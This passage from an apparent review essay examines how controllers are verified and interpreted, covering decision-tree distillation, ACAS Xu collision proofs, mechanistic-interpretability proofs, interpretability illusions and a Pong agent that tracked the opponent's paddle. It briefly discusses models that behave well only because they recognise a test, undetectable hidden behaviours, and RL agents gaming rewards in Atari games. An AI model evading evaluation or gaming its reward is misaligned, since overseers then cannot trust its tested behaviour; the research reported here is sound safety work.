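Bastani and colleagues also checked decision trees that balance a pole on a cart. A tree with a single test and two possible pushes kept the pole up in every trial while moving the cart to the right. The solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, though only for the first ten steps and under a simplified version of the physics. They then tried to prove stability for a cart that was not supposed to travel, meaning that the pole and cart settle back to their resting position after a disturbance. Both the tree and the network it came from had perfect scores, but neither was stable. The reward had only required that the pole not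 fall too far. To get a stable tree, they had to train it to imitate a controller derived from the equations of motion, and they could prove stability only for small disturbances. This is the kind of specification gap described earlier, and it was found because control engineers know to check for stability.

### Why larger systems cost more to check

A decision tree with 31 nodes has 16 end points, each of which assigns one action to one block of situations. A computer can answer many questions about a single decision by going through the 16 blocks. A typical neural network is built from units that pass on their input when it is positive (on) and output zero otherwise (off). The network follows a different linear rule for each pattern of on and off units. With 300 units, it has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

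Clever software can skip most of them, but there is a theoretical reason to think it cannot always do so. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer the same questions about different kinds of model. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed to answer grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no fast method exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

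| Question about a yes-or-no decision | Decision trees and similar diagrams | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse it? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do these inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | hard |
| Can some set of at most k inputs settle it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| With these inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | fast | hard | hard |

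The second question matters most for safety because it is about whether a statement holds across a whole region of inputs. The last two rows show that trees and weighted sums each make something hard that the other makes easy, so treating "readable" as a single quality is a mistake.

These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to check. Checking a tree is fast relative to its size, but a tree that imitates a complicated network may have to be large. Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for the original Atari version of Pong and 9,757 for a simulated running robot. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues object in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that trees from this method can have too many rules to count as interpretable. A computer can still verify such a tree, but an operator is unlikely to notice anything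 by reading it.

Verification times are hard to compare when they come from different software. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could shift before the Atari controller changed its action. With the decision tree, this took under three seconds for each of five situations. With a neural network, four of them took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and the fifth ran for an hour without an answer. The two calculations used different software, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that such a comparison partly measures the tools. When they timed only neural networks with a single tool, on 500 randomly generated questions for each task, the time still rose steeply with the size of the network.

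Kohler and colleagues used random questions because designing questions that cover all the risks is, in their words, "an open problem". A useful question about a simulated moon lander would be whether it ever fires its engine towards the ground when it is already low, but someone has to think of that question.

### Proof without understanding

A controller can be checked without being understood, provided somebody has thought of the right question to ask about it. The best-studied case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its rules originally filled a very large table. To save memory, engineers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 units, and nobody can read them the way an engineer reads the tank's rule.

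*Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver for networks like these and tests it on the prototype. The solver splits a unit into separate on and off cases only when it has to. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), putting off these splits is one reason the solver could verify safety properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. A typical property is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

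This property concerns a single decision, but preventing collisions depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft responds to them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore worked backwards from collisions. They took every way in which the two aircraft could be within 500 feet of each other and calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. Then they ran the networks on those earlier positions to check whether the networks would have given the command that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system begins to operate. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings.

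Bak and Tran found collisions even when they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft responded immediately, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. By making the rounding finer, they found some collisions that also occurred with the original networks and no rounding. They could prove the rounded system safe only with tighter restrictions on the aircraft's own speed. A system can therefore be unsafe even if every proof about its individual decisions is correct.

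Verification suits collision avoidance because the requirement that aircraft stay at least a certain distance apart covers almost everything people want from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed collision avoidance among the systems that can do without explanation. Verification is much less useful where the specification is badly incomplete, because a solver checks only the property it is given. Someone reading a controller can notice a missing property, just as they can think of a new test.

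### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

General solvers treat a network only as a series of arithmetic operations. Researchers who know how the network does its task may be able to prove the same thing with much less calculation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each transformer received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to name the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run them all. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, and establishing this took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network.

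The researchers then found that the networks give each number a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 whenever the number goes up by one, so the largest number dominates. The networks copy the number with the most weight to the output.

Because the researchers knew this structure, they did not have to try every input. They proved that if a network is right on certain simple sequences, containing at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied sequences built from those numbers. The number of cases therefore grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. With some further savings, the proof took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every input, but the accuracy they could guarantee fell to 95.3%. Relying on the mechanism still more heavily reduced the computation by another factor of about 16, but lowered the guaranteed accuracy to about 70%.

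The guarantee falls because researchers must assume in the proof that anything unexplained has the worst possible effect. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 inputs uncovered, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for the same amount of calculation, so the size of the guarantee also indicates how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can use this to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however they arrived at it.

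Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the idea to a disagreement between two published explanations of how small trained networks combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. They proposed a third explanation that combined parts of both. To test an explanation, they built an idealised network that follows it exactly and calculated the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer. They then calculated the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised network's. Wherever the margin is larger than this maximum difference, the real network must be right too.

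In this method, a false explanation can never make the guarantee too high. It makes the idealised network a poor match, which lowers the guarantee towards zero. This is a great advantage over a heat map or a written reason, which can persuade people even when it is wrong.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. One of the earlier explanations could not guarantee accuracy above zero for any network. The new one guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. When the researchers examined these failures, they found that many of the networks worked differently from the explanation, which nobody had noticed before. A more common test, which alters internal signals and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts, had been less informative.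 Its results favoured one of the earlier explanations even for a network that could not have worked in the way that explanation described.

A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence than a high one, because whoever built the proof may just have been too pessimistic. The computation saved by using a proof has no practical value for now, since trying every input took 2.2 seconds. It would matter for systems with too many inputs to try.

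### The problem of small errors

The main obstacle to proving that larger networks give the right answer is that small errors add up. Suppose a network's output includes 10,000 unexplained contributions, each of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the total is typically around 1. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. If the right answer wins by a margin of 10, the network is almost certainly right, but the proof can't establish it.

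Gross and colleagues found that small errors can make a guarantee worthless even for tiny transformers. They replaced several parts of a network with simplified versions, each nearly accurate. But when they allowed for the errors combining in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors cancel. An estimate of what typically happens could replace the guarantee, but it would not rule out failures in the rare cases that testing is most likely to miss.

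Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose looking for an answer in renormalisation, a group of methods that physicists use to decide which small details they can ignore. A physicist studying a magnet might combine neighbouring atoms into blocks, describe each block with a single value, adjust the forces between the blocks so that the large-scale predictions stay correct, and repeat. The physicist can leave quantities that shrink with every round out of the large-scale description, but must keep those that grow.

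Greenspan and colleagues want tools for neural networks that offer guarantees, "or at least diagnostics", for when it is safe to ignore the fine detail. Existing tools work at different levels of detail, with little guidance about which is right. For instance, a sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal signals into features that people can try to interpret. A small one may find a single feature for scientists, while a larger one may find separate features for Einstein and Turing.

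This research programme has not yet produced the guarantees. Physicists can usually sort details by distance or energy. Networks have no such obvious scale, and Greenspan and colleagues expect that researchers will have to discover one, probably by combining several candidates. Finding faults poses a further difficulty. A controller that fails on one rare input behaves almost exactly like one that doesn't, so a method may discard the details that contain the fault. A useful guarantee would have to limit the effect of the discarded details on the worst input as well as on the average one.

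### Explanations that match only in places

Most explanations of neural networks come with no proof, and researchers judge them by how well they match the network on a sample of inputs. Some explanations fail a more basic check. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, which erases everything the networks have learned. A heat map that explains a network's decisions should then change completely, but some popular methods produced nearly the same map because they mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture. An engineer using such a method to look for a fault would see much the same map whether or not the fault was there.

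Other explanations do match the network, but only on familiar inputs. For example, when the tank controller's power is limited, "u = −0.5x" describes its behavior exactly for every x between −2 and 2. At x = 10 the formula predicts a correction of −5 and a quick recovery, but the real controller applies −1 and the temperature keeps rising. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained networks on tasks such as matching brackets and completing computer code, then simplified the networks' internal signals with methods researchers commonly use. The simplified versions matched the originals well on the kind of data used in training and less well on new kinds.

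Distillation can introduce the same weakness. To keep their trees small, Kohler and colleagues removed inputs that stay constant during play, such as the positions of the ladders in one Atari game. This is sensible for that game, but the resulting tree could not respond if a ladder moved. People who run the tree can at least see that it does not use the ladder positions, but those who use it to explain a network that still chooses the moves may wrongly conclude that the network does not use them either.

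An explanation of a network can match it on the tested inputs but not on inputs that differ only slightly. Researchers usually test a circuit, the part of a network they believe produces a particular behaviour, by holding the rest of the network at fixed values and checking that the output stays nearly the same on some sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits this way for small image classifiers, then used a verifier to check whether the circuits still matched the network when the images changed very slightly. Only 19% of the circuits for handwritten digits did, 28% of those for traffic signs, and 47% of those for photographs of common objects.

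They also used the verifier during the search itself, and so found circuits that provably match across all such small changes. These circuits were only slightly larger. For digits, they averaged about 16 units instead of 13. But finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second, and about 50 minutes for the photographs. Verifiers cannot yet handle the largest networks, so researchers who study those still rely on sampling.

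An explanation that exactly reproduces a network's behaviour may not be the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with six parts and two yes-or-no inputs, whose output always equals the second input. One part copies the second input, so it reproduces the network's behaviour alone. A different pair of parts also reproduces it: one copies the first input, the other detects whether the two inputs differ, and together they determine the second. These two exact explanations have no parts in common, so an engineer who found one and disabled it might wrongly believe that the behaviour was gone.

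### Showing that something is absent

It is much easier to show that a network contains something than that it doesn't. If researchers find an internal signal that tracks whether the network is being tested, they can alter the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. If they find no such signal, the network may not have one, but the signal may also be spread thinly across many units, the researchers' tools may have missed it, or they may have seen it and misunderstood it.

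We can work out how much a clean search is worth. Let p be the chance, before the search, that a system has a certain fault, and let d be the chance that the search would find the fault if it were there. If the search never raises false alarms, the chance that the fault is present after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose the probability p that a system has a certain kind of fault is 20%. If a search that detects half of such faults finds nothing, the probability falls to 11%. If the search detects 90% of them, it falls to 2.4%. Lowering it to one in a thousand would require a search that detects 99.6%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate d by planting faults, but the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. For a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, both p and d are unknown.

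A rule as short as the cart's does not have this problem, because every input it uses is visible. One could try to make large networks more like this by running only the parts that people understand, so that anything hidden in the rest could do no harm. Distillation does this for small controllers, but it can add new faults, as it did with Pong. Nobody has an explanation of a large language model complete enough to run in place of the model. Inspection also has a limit in principle, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some deliberately hidden behaviours provably cannot be detected by any efficient method.

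Some researchers have changed their aims in response to these difficulties. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team was giving up the goal of complete understanding in favour of methods it can test on current models, using tasks connected to a definite safety goal. One example was a study by the AI company Anthropic of whether a Claude model recognises that it is being evaluated, in which adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal signals worked better than more complex methods.

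In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda also said he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple detectors trained to pick out one thing from a network's internal signals. He argued for using a portfolio of methods, each of which adds some confidence that a system is safe. On this view, inspection is worth having even though it misses a great deal, as long as it catches some of what other methods miss.

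How much inspection adds to testing depends on whether the two methods miss the same faults. Suppose tests of a system's behaviour miss 20% of serious faults and inspection misses 50%. If the two methods miss faults independently, only 10% escape both. If inspection misses every fault that the tests miss, 20% still escape and inspection has added nothing. Butler and Finelli discussed separately written programs that tended to fail together, which is a reason for caution about assuming independence.

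Inspection may catch some faults that testing misses. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test will pass the test, but researchers may still be able to detect that recognition in its internal signals. But investigators usually decide what to look for inside a network by thinking about the same dangers they test for from outside, so both methods may miss the same faults. Researchers can't work out from theory how often this happens, so they have to plant faults and record which ones each method finds.

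## Benchmark studies of controllers built to be read

Reading a controller helps only if engineers can build one that is short enough to read and still does its job. Many researchers have tried to build such controllers for benchmarks, which are standard tasks with an agreed score. They choose a form they consider readable, such as a short equation or a small tree, and measure how well the best controller of that form performs. Most of this work belongs to Doshi-Velez and Kim's least expensive level of evaluation because it involves no readers. It can show how much performance people give up for a readable controller, but it offers only a few examples, and no measurements, of whether readers find faults.

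### A short equation for the cart and pole

In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hein, Limmer and Runkler of Siemens compared eight ways of producing a controller for the cart and pole. In their version of the task, the pole may lean up to 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) either way, and the cart may move between positions −2.4 and 2.4. The controller sets a force between −10 and 10 newtons every 0.025 seconds.

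The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Each step adds 0 if the pole is nearly upright and the cart is near the centre, 1 if the pole has fallen or the cart has left the track, and 0.1 otherwise. Each step counts 3% less than the one before, and scoring stops after 100 steps, or 2.5 seconds. A controller that keeps the pole up and the cart on the track, but never gets the cart near the centre, therefore scores about 3.2, and one that fails immediately scores about 32.

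Operators would not let an untrained controller experiment on a power plant, so the researchers limited all eight methods to the same batch of 10,000 recorded transitions. Each transition gives a state, the force applied, the next state and the penalty. The researchers trained a small neural network on these records to predict how the cart and pole move, and most of the methods used this model to test candidate controllers. The researchers then scored the finished controllers on the original simulator, which stood in for a real machine.

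One of the methods, genetic programming, searches for equations by a process resembling breeding. It starts with a population of random equations and runs each one on the learned model from many starting states. It then repeatedly draws a few equations at random and picks the best as a parent. The computer stores every equation as a tree of operations, so two parents can exchange branches. If 3θ + ρ and θ + 2θ' exchange their second terms, the offspring are 3θ + 2θ' and θ + ρ. After many generations, the method returns the best equation it has found at each level of complexity, so an engineer can see how much each extra term improves performance.

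| Method | Form of the controller | Penalty on the learned model | Penalty on the real dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical linear controller | weighted sum of the four variables | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Hand-tuned PID controller | reacts to each error, its recent total and its rate of change | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Genetic programming | equation | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Tuned fuzzy rules | if-then rules with gradual boundaries | 1.82 | 2.69 |
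| Bred fuzzy rules | the same, but can leave out variables | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Neural policy | small neural network | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Neural value estimates | network that rates each possible push | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Online planner | no fixed rule | 1.25 | 4.20 |

The equations did slightly worse than the neural policy on the learned model and slightly better on the real dynamics, so readability did not hurt performance on this task. But the task is easy, and the classical controller, which is also readable, was not far behind. The figures for genetic programming are averages for the best equations of any length. One equation with only four terms scored 2.00 on the model and 2.73 on the real dynamics, so keeping it short barely hurt performance. Leaving out information hurt more, as a pair of fuzzy rules that used only three of the four variables scored 3.30.

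The online planner shows how a test on a learned model can mislead. At every step it searches for the sequence of pushes that works best on the model, makes the first push, and searches again. It had by far the lowest penalty on the model but came seventh out of eight on the real dynamics, probably because a planner that can choose any sequence tends to choose those that the model's errors make look best. An engineer who could test only on the model would have picked the planner. The neural policy transferred about as well as the equations, so readability was not what protected them. Both the policy and the equations are fixed rules, which leaves them less room to exploit the model's errors.

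### Reading two of the equations

The four-term equation sets the force to

6.98θ + 2θ' + ρ + 0.94ρ',

where θ is the pole's angle, θ' its angular speed, ρ the cart's position and ρ' its speed. Hein and colleagues compare it with the classical controller, 38.8θ + 10.1θ' + 2.8ρ + 3.9ρ'. They point out that the weights on angle and angular speed stand in nearly the same ratio in both, 3.5 and 3.8, and that the other weights are much smaller. Their reading stops there, but a control engineer could take it further with pencil and paper.

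Positive values mean "to the right" throughout. The first two terms push the cart right when the pole leans or falls to the right, which brings the cart back under the pole. The third term pushes the cart further right when it is already right of centre. This is needed because the cart can travel left without dropping the pole only if the pole leans left, and moving the cart right makes it lean left. A control engineer would know this, but a layman might think the sign was a mistake and reverse it, which would make the cart keep moving away from the centre. The classical controller has the same sign for the same reason.

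The one real difference in the ratios is that the classical controller gives angle about 14 times as much weight as position, while the learned equation gives it only 7 times as much. The effect is easiest to see at the edge of the track, where ρ = 2.4. With both speeds zero, the learned equation gives zero force there when θ is about −0.34, a lean of 20 degrees to the left. With any smaller lean to the left, or with the pole upright, it pushes the cart off the track. The classical controller's force changes direction at −0.17, or 10 degrees.

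Mechanics makes this fault partly unavoidable. To bring a resting cart back from the right with its pole upright, any controller must at some point move it further right than where it started. At the very edge there is no room to do so, and no controller could save the cart. The practical question is how close to the edge a cart can start and still recover. The equation does not answer this directly, but an engineer who has read it knows to test the controller by starting the cart at rest in several positions near the end of the track. An average penalty would not show where on the track the failures happen.

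Hein and colleagues also built a physical cart and pole with inexpensive sensors. A person drove it with a game pad to produce about 17,000 recorded transitions. Because the sensors are noisy, the controller received all readings and pushes from the last ten steps, 50 inputs in total. Genetic programming used five of them, and its first attempt balanced the pole:

25θ(now) − θ(9 steps ago) / (0.65 + θ'(8 steps ago)) + ρ(7 steps ago) + ρ'(1 step ago).

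While the pole turns slowly, the fraction's denominator stays near 0.65, so the fraction is about 1.5 times the old angle. The first two terms then amount to 23.5 times the present angle plus 1.5 times its change over the last nine steps. That change measures angular speed, so it serves the same purpose as 2θ' in the first equation. Sensor noise affects it less than it affects the difference between two successive readings.

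The division is more worrying. The denominator is zero at θ' = −0.65, and close to that value the fraction becomes very large and changes sign. The paper does not discuss this. On this machine, θ' is the change in angle from one step to the next, since the researchers' formula adds it to the old angle to get the new one. They do not give the units or the length of a step for the hardware. If both are the same as in the simulation, −0.65 means that the pole turns 37 degrees in a fortieth of a second. A metre-long pole that falls freely from upright is turning at about 2.6 radians per second when it reaches the 40-degree limit, which is 0.066 per step, or about a tenth of the dangerous value. If θ' were instead measured in radians per second, −0.65 would be an ordinary speed, and a balancing pole might pass through it often.

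The pole therefore can't reach −0.65 in normal use, but a bad sensor reading could produce that value. The machine calculates speeds by subtracting successive readings, so a single false angle could have this effect even while the pole stands still. The resulting push would be brief, and the motor's limits would cap it. An engineer could remove the risk by fixing the denominator at 0.65 and then checking that the pole stays up. This change alters the fraction by only about a tenth in normal use.

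Ordinary trials stay far from −0.65, so they would be unlikely to draw attention to it, whereas anyone who reads the equation can see the division. But the equation alone does not show whether the division is dangerous, and a reader who took θ' for a speed per second would have rejected a controller that works.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In this example, the reader found a fault that mattered. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for Atari video games, including Pong, whose decisions people can follow in stages. A program first lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between them, such as vertical distance. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER, the distillation method used in the earlier Pong proof, turns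 the network into a decision tree.

The agents played Pong well. On a scale from −21 to 21, the trees averaged 17.2 and ordinary networks trained on screen images averaged 16.4. But when the researchers followed a decision through the tree, they saw that the agent was largely ignoring the ball and relying on the vertical distance between its paddle and its opponent's.

An agent can meet the ball by copying the opponent's height, because the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide. As long as the opponent behaves this way, an agent's score in the standard game cannot show whether it is following the ball or the opponent.

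To check their reading, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the trees and the ordinary networks fell to the level of random play, about −20.7. An agent might also fail this test because the screen looks unfamiliar, so a second test keeps the opponent in view but makes it stand still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained on the standard game fell from 16.0 to −12.6 against this idle opponent. Networks trained against it from the start scored 18.1, so the altered game is winnable. The few people who tried both versions played badly but did about as well in each, averaging −13.7 in the standard game and −12.2 in the altered one.

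*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the idle-opponent test with six training algorithms. Five produced agents that scored between 5 and 20 in the standard game and between −18 and −13 in the altered one. With the sixth, IMPALA, the score fell only from 9 to 6. Many training algorithms therefore produce the fault, but not all do.

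After-the-fact explanations had not revealed that the ordinary networks were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that understood the game. They showed that the opponent's paddle was important, but not how the networks were using it.

Delfosse and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the problem previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents trained against two kinds of opponent, one that always tracked the ball and one that moved at random while the ball was travelling away from it. Its results suggested that agents facing the constant tracker used the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) cites earlier work in which a small change in the opponent's play completely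 confused a standard agent. People could therefore suspect the fault by thinking about how the opponent moves, without reading a controller, but the tree showed the exact quantity the agent was using.

The researchers fixed the fault by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training new agents, which averaged 17.5 in the standard game. These agents also played well when the opponent was invisible, but this was inevitable because they had never received any information about it. The standard-game result is more informative because it shows that an agent loses nothing there by not seeing its opponent. Once someone has diagnosed the fault, they can also fix an opaque agent by training it against the idle opponent. The tree was most useful for the diagnosis, since it led the researchers to a fault in networks that nobody could read.

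The researchers also corrected faults in the specification. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents stayed at the bottom and punched. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for progress towards the joey. In Skiing, they wanted an agent to pass between pairs of flags and first rewarded it according to its distance from them. The agent skied to a point between two flags and stopped, so they had to add a reward for speed. People could notice both faults by watching the agents play, without reading a tree.

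Readable agents still learned such shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues chose altered versions of 15 games, most of them easier than the originals, and had more than 120 people play both versions. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the games. The agents based on decision trees coped better than the ordinary networks, and their performance fell by less than 30% on nine games. But they still did much worse in most of the games where the researchers had changed the rules of play, not just the colours. A readable tree can still fail in a new situation if nobody has read it and found its shortcuts.

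### What readability costs

Readable controllers matched opaque ones on the cart and in Pong, and they sometimes do better in conditions not met in training. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) first trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that drove in nearly the same way. The programs could steer more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to new tracks.

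Controllers built to be read lose more performance when they have to coordinate many movements. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled neural networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 end points. The tree for the cart and pole scored 488, close to the network's 500, and the tree for landing a spacecraft outscored its network, 233 to 149. But a simulated running robot scored 5,023 with a tree and 8,898 with a network, and a two-legged walking robot scored 1,815 with a tree and 3,917 with a network. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the limit on the trees' size probably caused these losses. A larger tree might recover some of the performance, but even a tree with 1,024 end points is too large for a person to read.

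They therefore tried to shorten the trees afterwards. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often the controller visits each branch, and removes the least visited ones. It then runs the shorter tree and restores any branch whose removal lowers the score too much. This method cut a tree for the cart and pole from eight end points to six without hurting its performance. For one version of the spacecraft task, it cut the tree from 1,024 end points to 32, and the score fell from 90% of the network's to 78%.

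Pruning by visits and average score could make a controller less safe by removing a rarely visited branch meant for an emergency. If the emergency doesn't occur in the test runs, removing the branch won't lower the score. Bastani and colleagues added this kind of branch to repair their Pong tree. A pruned tree would be easier to read, but to catch the mistake, a reader would have to notice that a branch was missing. Ringer and Tokic record every accepted cut and its measured effect, so an expert could review what the method removed as well as what it left.

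*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) estimates the financial cost of readability for a 370-megawatt wind farm off the Belgian coast. The farm sells its expected output a day ahead, and every 15 minutes it pays or earns money for any difference between its output and what it sold. The price depends on whether the whole grid has too much or too little power, and the grid operator settles it only afterwards. Each minute, a controller must decide how far above or below its schedule the farm should run.

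The researchers first trained an opaque controller by reinforcement learning, then distilled it into a model that adds up separate effects. An engineer can view each effect that depends on a single input as a curve, and each effect that depends on two inputs together as a coloured grid. The full version had 15 effects. For a shorter version, the researchers used expert knowledge to select seven effects that a market expert could justify to the grid operator and the farm's owner. They then retrained this version, giving more weight to decisions with more money at stake.

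| Controller | Average cost per megawatt of capacity, per 15 minutes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | €3.22 | |
| Simple price threshold, common in industry | €1.47 | 54% |
| Small decision tree | €0.75 | 77% |
| Readable, 15 effects | €0.36 | 89% |
| Readable, 7 justifiable effects | €0.63 | 80% |
| The same, weighted by value | €0.58 | 82% |
| Opaque | €0.21 | 93% |

The final readable controller costs €0.37 more per megawatt per quarter-hour than the opaque one. If the six months of the test were typical, a farm of this size would lose about €4.8 million a year by using the readable controller instead of the opaque one, but would save about €11.5 million compared with using the price threshold. Bruninx and colleagues argue that operators rarely use opaque controllers of this kind because they cannot see how they work. If so, the comparison with the price threshold is the relevant one.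 They tested the controller in simulation, using real data from the farm and the grid, and have not yet tried it on the farm itself.

Most of the added cost comes from the experts' choices rather than from making the controller readable. Switching from the opaque controller to the 15 visible effects added €0.15, and reducing these to seven justifiable ones added another €0.27. One of the effects the experts rejected made the farm produce more when it was ahead of its schedule for the current 15 minutes, and less when it was behind. This makes sense when the controller has deliberately cut production and is continuing to do so. But a farm can also be ahead because the wind is stronger than forecast, and the controller would then raise production further, whatever the grid needed. The researchers replaced the effect with one that accounts for the forecast error.

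They kept another effect that had surprised them. They expected the controller to cut production more as prices became more negative, but it cut especially sharply between −€150 and −€200 per megawatt-hour. They then found that prices in that range were more likely to stay negative until settlement, which supported the controller's behavior. A possible reason is that other companies' controllers start to react only at lower prices, and their combined reaction can push the price back up.

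It is harder to say whether the experts were right to remove those effects. Removing them made the controller worse on the study's only score. The experts may have removed behaviour that would harm the grid in ways the score does not measure, or useful behaviour that they could not explain. To find out, someone would have to test both versions in conditions where the suspected harm could occur.

We can also learn little about the opaque controller from the readable one. The seven-effect version accounts for only 57% of the variation in the opaque controller's actions, and even an opaque imitation accounts for only 72%. This would matter only if the farm ran the opaque controller and used the readable one to explain it.

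Engineers can also keep an opaque controller and study it from outside. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this for industrial air compressors in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. Their neural controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one. They gave it test inputs, including extreme ones, to see whether its responses made physical sense, and estimated how much each input contributed to its decisions. Pressure and forecast demand mattered most, as an engineer would hope. That alone doesn't show the controller is reliable, since the heat maps in Pong also picked out sensible objects. The compressor researchers say that rare situations need more work before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical use.

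Language models have made readable controllers easier to produce because they can write and revise control programs. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model proposes programs, a simulator scores them, and the next round starts from the best ones. The resulting programs still earned a lower average reward than neural networks. *Code to Control* (2026) produces programs from interaction and reward alone, without natural-language instructions or a ready-made library of movements for the task. The trade-off between readability and performance probably varies from task to task. When Kohler and colleagues compared several forms of controller across many tasks, no form offered the best trade-off in all of them.

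### Calling a controller readable

These trade-offs depend on the easier-to-read controller really being readable, which the studies mostly take for granted. Hein and colleagues say openly that they first claim a class of models is interpretable and then look for the best controller in that class. Kohler and colleagues observe that researchers have no agreed definition of a readable controller, so any claim that a controller is readable depends on the definition chosen.

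*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) shows how loosely the label "interpretable" can be applied. One of the decision boundaries it describes this way, for the game Ms. Pac-Man, begins 7.37 + 0.000277x₂ − 0.000194x₄ − 0.0083x₅ and continues through five more numbered variables. It is a weighted sum, like the equation for the cart, but to check a sign, a reader would first have to find out what x₅ stands for and then work out whether 0.0083 is a large weight for it.

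In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) evolved short lists of rules that performed about as well as neural networks on the cart-pole task and two other simple tasks. The user can set the number of rules in advance, and the controller obeys the first rule whose conditions hold. Each rule is easy to understand alone, but the fifth applies only when none of the first four do, so a reader has to keep those in mind too. The effort of reading a list therefore grows faster than its length.

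*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes programs that decide the order of jobs. In theory, deeper programs perform better, but the researchers limited the depth to four because large programs are hard for people to understand. They also had ChatGPT explain one of the resulting programs in words. The controller was meant to avoid the need for after-the-fact explanation, but a reader who doubts the explanation can at least compare it with the program that actually runs.

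Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of end points in a tree, but they acknowledge that a larger tree with clear terms may be easier to understand than a smaller one. The two equations for the cart illustrate the problem, since both have four terms and fit on one line. Anyone who knows the mechanics of a balanced pole can check the first, but judging the second also requires knowing the units, the length of a step and how the sensors fail.

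## Experiments in which people look for faults in a system

An engineer might notice or overlook the risky division in the cart's second equation, or the emergency branch missing from a pruned tree. To find out whether people notice such faults, researchers have to show them a system and count the faults they find. In the experiments below, people judge a whole system before anyone relies on it. In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew some of the faults, so they could score the answers.

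### A structured review of a game-playing agent

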